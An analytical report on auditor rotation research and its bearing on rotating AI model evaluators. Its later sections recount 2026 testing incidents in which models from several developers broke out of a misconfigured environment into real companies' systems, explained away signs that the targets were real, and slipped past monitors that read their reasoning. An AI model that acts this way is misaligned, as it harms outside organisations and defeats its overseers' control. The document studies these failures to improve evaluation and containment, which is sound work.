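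### What counts as a good audit

Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, because the errors an auditor misses usually stay hidden. The most common of their indirect measures is based on accruals, the difference between a company's profit and the cash it receives. If a company delivers $10 million of goods in December and the customer pays in February, the sale adds to this year's profit but not its cash. Researchers estimate how large accruals should be, given the company's size and sales, and treat the unexplained remainder as a sign that managers may have manipulated the figures.

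| Measure | What researchers count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual accruals | Accruals that the business doesn't explain | Honest accounting choices and changes in the business produce them too |
| Restatements | Published accounts that the company later has to correct | Errors that nobody ever finds |
| Going-concern warnings | Opinions that doubt whether the company will survive | They are rare, and an auditor may issue one to protect itself from lawsuits |
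| Inspection findings | Audits in which an inspector finds too little evidence for the opinion | Inspectors see few audits, and the accounts may be right anyway |
| Audit adjustments | Corrections the auditor obtains before publication | Careless drafts need more corrections, however good the auditor |
| Conservatism | How much faster the accounts recognise losses than gains | Cautious accounts can also be inaccurate |

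An auditor's loyalty to a client and inattention from habit can leave the same error in the accounts, so researchers can't tell from these measures which one caused it. They have to infer the cause from the timing. Loyalty is a likely cause if audit quality changes when the auditor no longer hopes to keep the client. Habit is more likely if old errors are found just after a new auditor arrives.

### Firm rotation in Italy

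Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, so researchers can measure the effects of rotation instead of forecasting them. In *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues compared fees, working hours and the quality of reported profits at different points in an auditor's term.

Incoming firms charged 16% less than normal in their first year and worked 17% more hours, so they earned about 28% less per hour. Their later fees were higher than normal and more than made up for the discount. Outgoing firms didn't cut their effort, but Cameran and colleagues found that they charged 7% more in their final year. Rotation therefore did raise costs, as GAO's respondents had predicted, though clients paid much of the increase after the first year.

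The quality of reported profits was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than later in the auditor's term. Cameran and colleagues conclude that Italy's experience doesn't support compulsory rotation. Their result fits the warning that a new audit firm needs time to understand the client's business.

*Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016), a second Italian study, suggests another explanation for a similar pattern. Italian companies appointed an auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice, for a maximum of nine years. The paper argues that an audit firm has a motive to please the client during its first two terms because it wants to be reappointed, whereas after the third term it has to leave regardless. The study measured audit quality by conservatism and found that it was lower in the first two terms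 than in the third.

These two explanations lead to opposite policies. If audits improve because the firm is learning about its client, a nine-year limit removes the firm just when its knowledge is most useful. If they improve because the firm can no longer hope for renewal, the limit causes the improvement, and abolishing it would undo that. Learning should raise quality steadily, with the largest gains early on, while losing the prospect of renewal should cause a jump after year six. Lower quality in the first three years fits the learning explanation better, and lower quality in years four to six fits the renewal explanation. Both may be true, since a firm may know little about its client in the first year and also want to please it in the sixth to win renewal.

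Neither study can show how Italian audits would have turned out without the rule. Every listed company had to follow it, so the researchers could compare only early years with late ones.

### Partner changes in the United States

Until 2017, US companies didn't have to disclose who led their audits, so most researchers had to guess when a partner had changed. Gipper and colleagues got the names, hours and inspection results from the PCAOB's confidential files. Their data cover 3,852 partner changes at 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. About 62% of the changes were compulsory because the partner had reached the five-year limit.

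The study compared each client with itself over the five years of a partner's term, adjusting for calendar year and for how long the firm had served the client. If partners grew too friendly with clients or too set in their ways, audit quality should have fallen towards the fifth year and recovered under the successor. Almost none of the measures followed this pattern. Unusual accruals, corrected accounts, going-concern warnings and inspection findings were all unrelated to the partner's time with the client.

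The exception was the timing of announcements. Companies were more likely to announce corrections to earlier accounts in the first two years after a new partner arrived, as one would expect if the newcomer noticed mistakes the previous partner had overlooked. But the mistakes were no more common in accounts from a partner's later years.

Gipper and colleagues argue that their tests were sensitive enough to detect a decline. That holds for accruals, where they could have detected a change of 0.07% of a company's assets per year, or $700,000 for a company with assets of $1 billion. It is less convincing for inspection findings, because the PCAOB inspected only about a tenth of the audits each year. When the researchers counted only major faults that audit firms found in their own inspections, the rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each year of a partner's term, from an average of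 8.8%. A rise like that would appear by chance about one time in 11 if the underlying rate were constant, so it is only weak evidence of a decline.

The study also can't show whether five years is the right limit. A partner who stayed for 15 years might well become careless, but no partner in the data was allowed to stay that long. Gipper and colleagues suggest that the limit may be short enough to prevent any serious decline, or that lawsuits and inspections keep American auditors careful anyway.

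Partner rotation may also change too little to show up in such measures. The median lead partner accounts for only about 4.5% of audit hours, so a change of partner can leave most of the work with people who did it the year before. Larger clients seem to have the incoming partner "shadow" the outgoing one during the final year. This reduces the loss of knowledge, but the new partner may also pick up the old one's assumptions.

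Costs changed much as they had in Italy, but by less. Hours rose and fees fell in a new partner's first year, and both changes reversed over the rest of the term. Fees fell mainly in cities where audit firms competed hard, probably because clients there could more credibly threaten to leave. The conclusions about quality, fees and hours are the same in the version published in *The Accounting Review* in 2021.

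Companies in the sample also changed audit firms 431 times, though no law required it. New firms were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's internal controls, the checks a company uses to catch its own errors. But PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find fault with the new firm's first audit. A new firm may notice problems that its predecessor had accepted, but do a poorer audit because it doesn't yet know the company well. Companies that choose to change auditors are often in trouble, so both effects might be smaller when a healthy company is forced to change.

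When a partner left an engagement before the five-year limit without an obvious reason such as retirement or promotion, the final year's audit was more likely to have serious inspection findings and the accounts were more likely to need correction. Audit firms apparently remove some partners for bad work before the limit. A study that doesn't separate these removals from compulsory rotations could credit the five-year rule with improvements that came from replacing weak partners.

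### Partner changes in China

Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied compulsory partner changes in China using a more direct measure, records of the adjustments that auditors made to companies' draft accounts. Investors elsewhere rarely see these adjustments because companies publish only the corrected version. Adjustments were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first.

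A fresh look can't easily explain the increase in the last year, because the old partner was still in charge. Partners may have become stricter because they knew a successor would soon read their files, or because they no longer had to maintain a good relationship with the client. A fresh look better explains the increase in the first year, though managers might also have submitted bolder drafts to see what a new partner would accept.

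Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, help to explain why the results of rotation differ between China and the United States. They followed 273 Chinese listed companies between 2004 and 2011 and found better audits in the three years after a compulsory change of partner. The gains were largest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. They found no improvement where legal institutions were more developed or a few large firms dominated, both of which are true of the market for American listed companies. Rotation may therefore help most where auditors have few other reasons to audit carefully.

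A partner who expects to return to a client has less reason to break ties with it. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* examines Chinese partners who returned to a former client after the compulsory break. They tended to treat the client more favourably, qualifying their opinions less often than partners who weren't returning. The paper's conclusions are preliminary, but they support a long break, such as the five years the SEC requires.

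### Why the European limit is hard to test

The EU's ten-year limit took effect slowly because companies with long-serving auditors got extra time. An audit firm that had served a company since 1990 could not renew its appointment after June 2020. Under the transitional rules reproduced by Better Regulation, a firm that had started in 2000 could continue until June 2023. A firm appointed in 2010 could stay until 2020, or until 2030 in a country that allows a ten-year extension by tender.

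Staggered deadlines let researchers compare companies that had to change auditors with similar companies that didn't yet have to. But the companies with the earliest deadline had kept an auditor for at least 20 years, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. The first deadline also fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, which upset the usual relationship between profit and cash and makes accruals a poor guide for that year. Where tenders are allowed, a company can choose whether to change firms at ten years, so comparing those that changed with those that stayed has the same weakness as the American data on firm changes.

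European rules require audit partners to rotate as well as firms, so researchers must also separate the effects of the two requirements. According to *Empirical evidence* (Pettinicchio, 2020), requiring both kinds of rotation brings in fresh eyes more often and may make outgoing auditors more critical, but it gives a firm less reason to invest in understanding a client it will soon lose. To measure what the firm limit adds, a study has to compare companies that change both firm and partner with companies that change only the partner. Simply comparing audits before and after a change of firm would attribute to firm rotation any effect that a new partner alone could have produced.

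Italy's much older rule is therefore still the more informative European evidence, although its auditors faced renewal every three years and most auditors in the EU don't. ICAS, the Scottish accountants' institute, reviewed the wider literature on firm rotation and found some evidence that rotation makes auditors look more independent, but inconclusive evidence on whether it improves audits.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

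All the studies described so far looked for patterns in existing records. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, on pollution auditors rather than financial ones. Factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and randomly assigned 473 plants either to keep this system or to try a new one.

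The new system differed in several ways:

1. The regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
3. Independent engineers went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the repeat measurements earned more.

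Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the plant was really releasing. For particulates (soot and dust), they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because the regulator could now see which ones broke the law.

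This is much stronger evidence than any of the rotation studies provide, because random assignment made the two groups of plants alike at the start and the engineers could measure the true values. A company's accounts can't be checked against a comparable measurement, since they depend on judgements such as how many customers will fail to pay.

But the experiment doesn't isolate rotation. Many plants in the new system got an auditor they hadn't used before, but they also got the new payment arrangement, the repeat measurements and the bonus. A separate group of plants that changed auditors but still chose and paid them would have shown the effect of a new auditor alone. That effect would probably have been small. The reports clustered just below the limit, which looks like deliberate falsehood rather than a blind spot, and a new auditor paid by the plant would have had the same motive to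 lie.

### How far rotation reduces loyalty and brings fresh scrutiny

A term limit can weaken an auditor's loyalty to a client by reducing the future profit the auditor could lose. Suppose a client brings an audit firm $200,000 of profit a year. A firm that expects to keep the client for another 20 years would risk $4 million by quarrelling with the client's managers. With a strict ten-year limit, the firm would risk $1.8 million in its first year, $1 million in its fifth and nothing in its tenth. The financial motive to please the client therefore lasts for most of the ten years and disappears only at the end. This fits the finding by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta that audits in Italy were better in the auditor's final term.

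Letting a firm extend its term through a tender weakens this effect. A European firm in its tenth year may hope for ten more, so it again has $2 million to lose, at a point when a strict limit would have removed that stake. Partner rotation doesn't reduce the firm's stake. It can loosen personal ties, and the adjustments that Chinese partners made in their last year suggest that this sometimes matters, but Gipper and colleagues found little evidence of this in the United States.

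The evidence that rotation brings fresh scrutiny is somewhat better. In China, new audit partners made more adjustments in their first year. In the United States, companies disclosed more corrections to past accounts after a change of partner, and new audit firms reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls. Each finding has another possible explanation, but all three suggest fresh scrutiny, and they come from different countries and measures.

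Changing audit firms brings fresh scrutiny, but the lower quality of reported profits after a change in Italy and inspection findings in the United States suggest that some knowledge of the client is lost. Changing only the partner preserves more of that knowledge but brings a less fresh view. The client still pays for the audit under both kinds of rotation, and a new firm that hopes to keep the client has as much reason as the old one to avoid a dispute.

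## Rotating the evaluators of AI models

An evaluator can keep all its test questions secret and still fail to test for an important hazard. The main reason to replace AI evaluators periodically is that a new one might test for it. How much the change helps depends on how differently the two evaluators work.

### When two evaluators miss the same hazard

Suppose each of two evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a particular hazard. If their misses are independent, both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Real misses are rarely independent, so the true figure is probably higher.

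Call the chance of a miss q and the correlation between the two evaluators' misses ρ. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the evaluators always miss the same hazards. If a miss counts as 1 and a find as 0, each evaluator's result has a variance of q(1 − q), and the two results have a covariance of ρq(1 − q). Adding the covariance to the independent figure gives the chance that both miss:

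P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

With q = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195.

| Correlation between misses | Chance that both miss | Chance that the second finds a hazard the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 14% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

Replacing an evaluator with a very similar one gains little. At a correlation of 0.8 between the two, the new evaluator finds only one in seven of the hazards the old one missed.

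A second evaluator's independence from the first can matter more than its thoroughness. If the first evaluator misses 30% of hazards, adding one that misses 60% independently leaves 18% missed by both. Adding one that misses only 30%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, leaves 19.5%.

Adding more evaluators of the same kind also soon stops helping much. A correlation of 0.5 could arise because all evaluators look for half of the hazards in the same way, perhaps from the same published list, and so find or miss them together, while they search for the other half independently. Two evaluators then miss 19.5% of hazards and three miss 16.4%, but adding more can't bring the miss rate below 15%. To get below that, the developer needs an evaluator who doesn't rely on the list.

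### Taking turns or testing together

A developer with two evaluators can use one this year and the other next year, or have both test every model. Suppose a model has 100 hazards and the correlation between the evaluators' misses is 0.5. The first evaluator misses about 30 hazards. If the second tests the same model before release, it finds about 10 of those. If the developer rotates the evaluators instead, those 10 remain in the released model until the second evaluator takes over.

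By then the developer may have replaced the model. Rotation still helps with faults that carry over from one model to the next, such as a gap in the developer's procedures or a badly built test environment. But a hazard that first appears in the new model gets only one evaluation, so it is missed 30% of the time, the same as without rotation.

Parallel testing costs about twice as much per model. If the developer instead splits one budget between the two evaluators, each has less time. Suppose this raises each one's chance of missing a hazard from 30% to 40%. If their misses are independent, both miss a hazard 16% of the time, a large improvement on the 30% for one evaluator with the whole budget. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 28% of the time, which is hardly better than using one evaluator.

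Testing in parallel also helps a developer estimate how many faults remain, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the first evaluator finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first had found. The second evaluator found half of the faults that the first did, so if the two worked independently, it probably found about half of all the faults. That makes about 20 in total, of which the two have found 16. If the two tend to notice the same faults, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Evaluators who take turns on different models can't provide this estimate.

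A developer could combine the two approaches by keeping one evaluator for several years to provide continuity and changing a second one with each model to bring in new ideas before release.

### One firm behind incidents at four developers

Events in 2026 showed a risk of rival developers sharing an evaluator. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered the computer systems of outside organisations during tests by Irregular, whose clients include all four developers. Irregular, founded in 2023, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks before their developers release them. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* puts its staff at roughly 45, and Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* at about 35.

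Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the incidents to a misconfiguration that left internet access open during the tests. The instructions for each test told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, and when models came across real systems, they treated them as part of the exercise. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration until Anthropic found it.

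OpenAI (2026) gives the same explanation for its incident and adds that Irregular told it about related incidents at other companies, from the same testing environment. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), an Irregular spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Google's cases came last. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed all four companies' incidents had this cause.

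| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a separate incident, in which its models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its own test records and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
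| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta discloses an incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms that its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May |

In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, and said that the same partner had built all four tests. Anthropic doesn't name the partner in that assessment, but in its July account it names Irregular as the partner for the first three. Some of Irregular's tests were therefore open to the internet by mistake about six months before anybody noticed.

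Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how far the fault extended. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces it to a single test scenario, in which the name of a made-up company happened to match a real website. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, and only one had the matching name. The companies agree that an open internet connection was the common cause, but Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He seems to be right, since Anthropic describes three affected scenarios.

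Sharing an evaluator helped spread the warning to OpenAI, which heard about the problem two days after Irregular did, but the public had to wait much longer. When Martin (2026) asked Irregular in early August whether other clients had been affected, the firm declined to say (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google had known about its own cases since late July but judged that it didn't have to disclose them, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). A company choosing an evaluator in August could not have known how many of Irregular's clients the problem had affected.

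### What a fresh evaluator might have noticed

A new evaluator who only read the test records would probably have missed the runs in which a model entered a real system. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six. Someone who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one of the six. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company generally reviewed only a sample of test records after the fact, using automated tools.

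Checking the setup would have been far easier, because anyone who tried to open an outside website from inside the test environment would have found the open connection at once. Another firm would also have built its own environment, avoiding Irregular's mistake but perhaps making a different one.

Tests at the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that moving the evaluations there from Irregular would not have kept every model within bounds, but that somebody might have noticed the breaches within days rather than months. The institute had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools. In a test that started on 25 July, it identified 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond what it had authorised. OpenAI reports that the institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July and that staff contained the activity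 within roughly an hour.

The incidents also exposed a second blind spot, in Anthropic's own pre-release tests of how its models behave. These tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted systems. Anthropic built a simulated exercise like this after the incidents. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying of the four incidents, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. At that rate, the chance of seeing no such action in three runs is less than 1%. Two newer models did so in about 30% of runs, so ten runs would almost certainly have revealed the problem in them too.

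The hazard was therefore common enough to find if anyone had looked for it. Finding it would have been harder than it looks in hindsight, because Anthropic modelled the new exercise on an incident it already knew about. Anthropic also warns that results from a simulation may not carry over to real systems.

One small piece of evidence suggests that bringing in an outsider helps, even before the outsider starts work. Anthropic had arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents. Before the investigation began, Anthropic's staff were collecting records for METR when they found a set that their first search had missed. Those records contained the January incident.

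Anthropic also learned more about the incidents by changing its method, even though the evaluator stayed the same. In July, after reading the models' written reasoning, it concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures. It later reran parts of the tests with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity, and concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

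Automatic monitors can share a blind spot with the model they watch. Anthropic tested some new monitors on its first three incidents. Those that read the model's reasoning after the fact caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The filters that ship with one of Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three. Adding a second monitor that reads the same reasoning would be much like hiring a second evaluator whose errors have a correlation close to 1 with the first's.

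### Independence without term limits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest proposal for outside scrutiny of AI developers. It calls for auditors to check developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, which might include a model's inner workings, records of decisions and interviews with staff. The audits would cover a whole company as well as its individual models. Such an auditor could have asked who was checking the environments where outside firms ran their tests.

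They recommend several protections for auditors' independence:

- Payment never depends on the audit's result, and auditors disclose their financial ties to the developer.
- Lead auditors hold no shares directly in the companies they audit.
- People who move between a developer and an audit organisation observe a cooling-off period.
- Standard contract terms make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor.
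- An oversight body, modelled on the regulator that inspects US financial auditors, sets standards and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

None of these protections requires evaluators to rotate. The cooling-off period applies to people who change jobs, such as an engineer who leaves OpenAI and wants to lead an audit of it. It doesn't require someone who has audited OpenAI's models for years to take a break. Brundage and colleagues' section on independent auditors sets no limit on how long a person or firm may audit the same developer.

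They come closest to arguing for rotation when they say the field needs a broad pool of auditors rather than a "small set of repeat auditors". A broad pool would bring more varied methods and make the field less dependent on any one organisation. But it would only make rotation possible, not require it, since a developer could keep one auditor from a pool of 50 for 20 years.

The paper also describes a benefit of sharing evaluators. An auditor that works with several developers can compare them and pass on good practice. If it finds a weakness at one, it can look for the same weakness at the others. Irregular's warning to OpenAI is an example, although that warning was about Irregular's own mistake. The paper acknowledges that shared auditors may also pass one company's confidential information to another.

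Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that evaluate AI models and would gain from wider use of outside audits. The proposal is still fairly demanding of auditors. It treats the usual arrangement, in which the developer picks and pays its auditor, as a known source of trouble and calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

One alternative is to stop developers from choosing and directly paying their evaluators, as the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat did for the firms being audited. All developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and a third party would assign an evaluator to each model for a fixed fee. An evaluator would then lose nothing by embarrassing a developer. If the third party assigned evaluators at random from a pool of six, a developer would get the same one twice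 in a row only one time in six, so evaluators would rotate often without a term limit.

Random assignment is harder when evaluators have different skills. An evaluator that knows how to test whether a model will help with biological weapons may know little about hacking, so the third party would have to draw from a separate list for each hazard. Some of those lists might contain only one or two evaluators.

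### Counting years or counting models

Term limits copied from financial audit would hardly affect today's AI evaluators. Irregular began work in 2023, so a ten-year limit like the European Union's would let it keep even its first client until 2033. A five-year limit, like the American rule for lead partners, would let it keep that client until 2028.

METR took on several reviews of Anthropic's work in less than a year. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the company's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the February version and one of the March revision. In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the incidents. Nothing suggests that METR has become lenient, and its knowledge of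 the first report presumably helped it to assess the next one. But an auditor of company accounts would need several years to review the same client that many times.

A limit for AI evaluators would make more sense if it counted models or reviews rather than years. Suppose a developer releases a major model every three months. Under a five-year limit, one evaluator could test 20 models in a row. A limit of four models would bring in a new evaluator about once a year.

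Outsiders can't enforce such a limit without knowing who tested which model. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that developers sometimes don't reveal who the evaluator was. Publishing the names of each model's evaluators would be an easy first step, and would also show when several developers relied on the same firm.

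Developers can also test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, when each ran its own tests on the other's models. A rival has tests the developer didn't write and good reason to search hard for faults. But rivals compete for the same customers, so they are unlikely to show each other their unreleased models and trade secrets. Such an exchange also wouldn't reveal a fault in a test environment that both companies get from the same supplier.

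Irregular doesn't seem to have lost clients over the incidents so far. Globes reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing to work with it. This may be sensible, since a firm that has just made a serious mistake has good reason to check its test environments carefully. Dropping evaluators after every mistake they reported would also give them a reason not to report mistakes. But term limits are meant to interrupt loyalty to a supplier, and neither developer's decision shows whether a competitor would now find something that Irregular still overlooks.

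### The price of changing evaluators

Few people know how to test the strongest models. A firm of 35 to 45 people was testing models for four of the largest developers, so a developer required to replace it would have had few candidates. If all four had switched to the same replacement, they would again have shared one evaluator's blind spots. A rotation rule therefore also needs to stagger the changes or spread the developers across different firms.

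The shortage also makes it hard for evaluators to be financially independent. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same amount would need seven to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%, and there may not be eleven developers of leading models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators could earn some of their income from other work.

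New evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems, and developers rarely allow much. Irregular says it typically delivers results within 48 to 72 hours, after running thousands of simulations. A firm whose software already connects to a developer's systems may be able to work that fast, but a newcomer probably couldn't. Such short deadlines also leave little time to check whether a test environment is sealed. By contrast, METR's initial agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

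Each change of evaluator also gives another organisation access to an unreleased model, often with its safeguards reduced. Under a limit of four models, a developer that releases one every three months would give that access to five firms in five years. After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of precautions:

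1. The test environment has no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
2. Before testing begins, the model tries to escape from the environment under close supervision.
3. The evaluator confirms that the task has a solution.
4. The instructions state which systems the model may touch, and phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment.
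5. A monitor follows the model's actions and ends the run if it leaves the permitted area.

A new evaluator has to set all this up before its first test. To test for nuclear hazards, it also needs staff with security clearance. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Rotating among three cleared specialists who trained in the same laboratory would add little new.

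Changing evaluators also makes results harder to compare over time. Suppose one evaluator finds that a model completes 40% of its hacking tasks, and a year later a second evaluator reports 55% for a newer model. The newer model may be better, the second evaluator's tasks may be easier, or both. To tell how much each contributed, the second evaluator can also test the old model, if the developer has kept it available. If the old model scores 50% on the new tasks, the easier tasks account for 10 of the 15 points and the newer model's improvement for the other 5. The speech and translation programmes at DARPA and NIST solved the same problem by keeping one guarded test unchanged from year to year.

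Rotation can weaken evaluation if the developer controls it. A company that dislikes a critical report can replace its author and say it wanted a fresh perspective. Developers can already exclude an evaluator. Infosecurity Magazine cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos 5.1 model from the UK's AI Security Institute. Whatever the reason, the institute could not insist on access. A term limit would prevent developers from selecting their evaluators only if it also guaranteed each evaluator a minimum term and let someone other than the developer choose the successor.

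### People, firms, methods and test sets

| What changes | What the change addresses | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| The person who leads the testing | One person's habits and friendships | The firm's test environments, software and fee |
| The firm | Faults in the old firm's environments, and hazards its staff never considered | Hazards that the whole field overlooks, and the developer's control over who tests |
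| The method | Hazards that the old kind of test could not reveal | Pressure to please the client |
| The test set | Scores inflated by leaks or by practice on similar tasks | Hazards outside the subjects that the set covers |

Replacing the lead tester at Irregular would probably have left the test environment and its open internet connection in place. Replacing the questions would have removed the made-up company name that matched a real website, but models in the other scenarios could still have reached the internet. Hiring a different firm would have brought a new environment. None of these changes would necessarily have shown how a model behaves when it meets a real system and can't finish its task, which required a different kind of test.

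Changing the firm also would not have improved the developers' own monitoring. Anthropic and Meta both relied on Irregular to seal the environment, and the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned in a letter whether Meta's own containment, detection of unusual activity and rules for reducing a model's safeguards were adequate. A developer can add a second check without replacing its evaluator by inspecting the evaluator's setup itself.

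Changing methods may be the cheapest way to look for untested hazards, since a developer can ask its existing evaluator to spend part of each contract on something it has never tried. For example, an evaluator that normally scores successful attacks might spend a fifth of its time studying what a model does after it reaches a system it was supposed to leave alone. The evaluator's staff will still have the same assumptions, so they may choose a new test that resembles the old ones. Having an outsider, such as a bank's security team or a rival evaluator, suggest the test would reduce that risk.

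When evaluators adopt the same precautions, their methods become more alike. Anthropic's rule that tasks must have a solution is sensible, because models that can't finish a task are more likely to go outside the test. But The Indian Express reports that Irregular sometimes gave models impossible tasks on purpose and scored the techniques they used. Anthropic itself now runs an exercise with no permitted solution, inside a simulation. If every outside evaluator follows the rule and stops setting such tasks, only the developer will still be checking for the behaviour that caused trouble in 2026.
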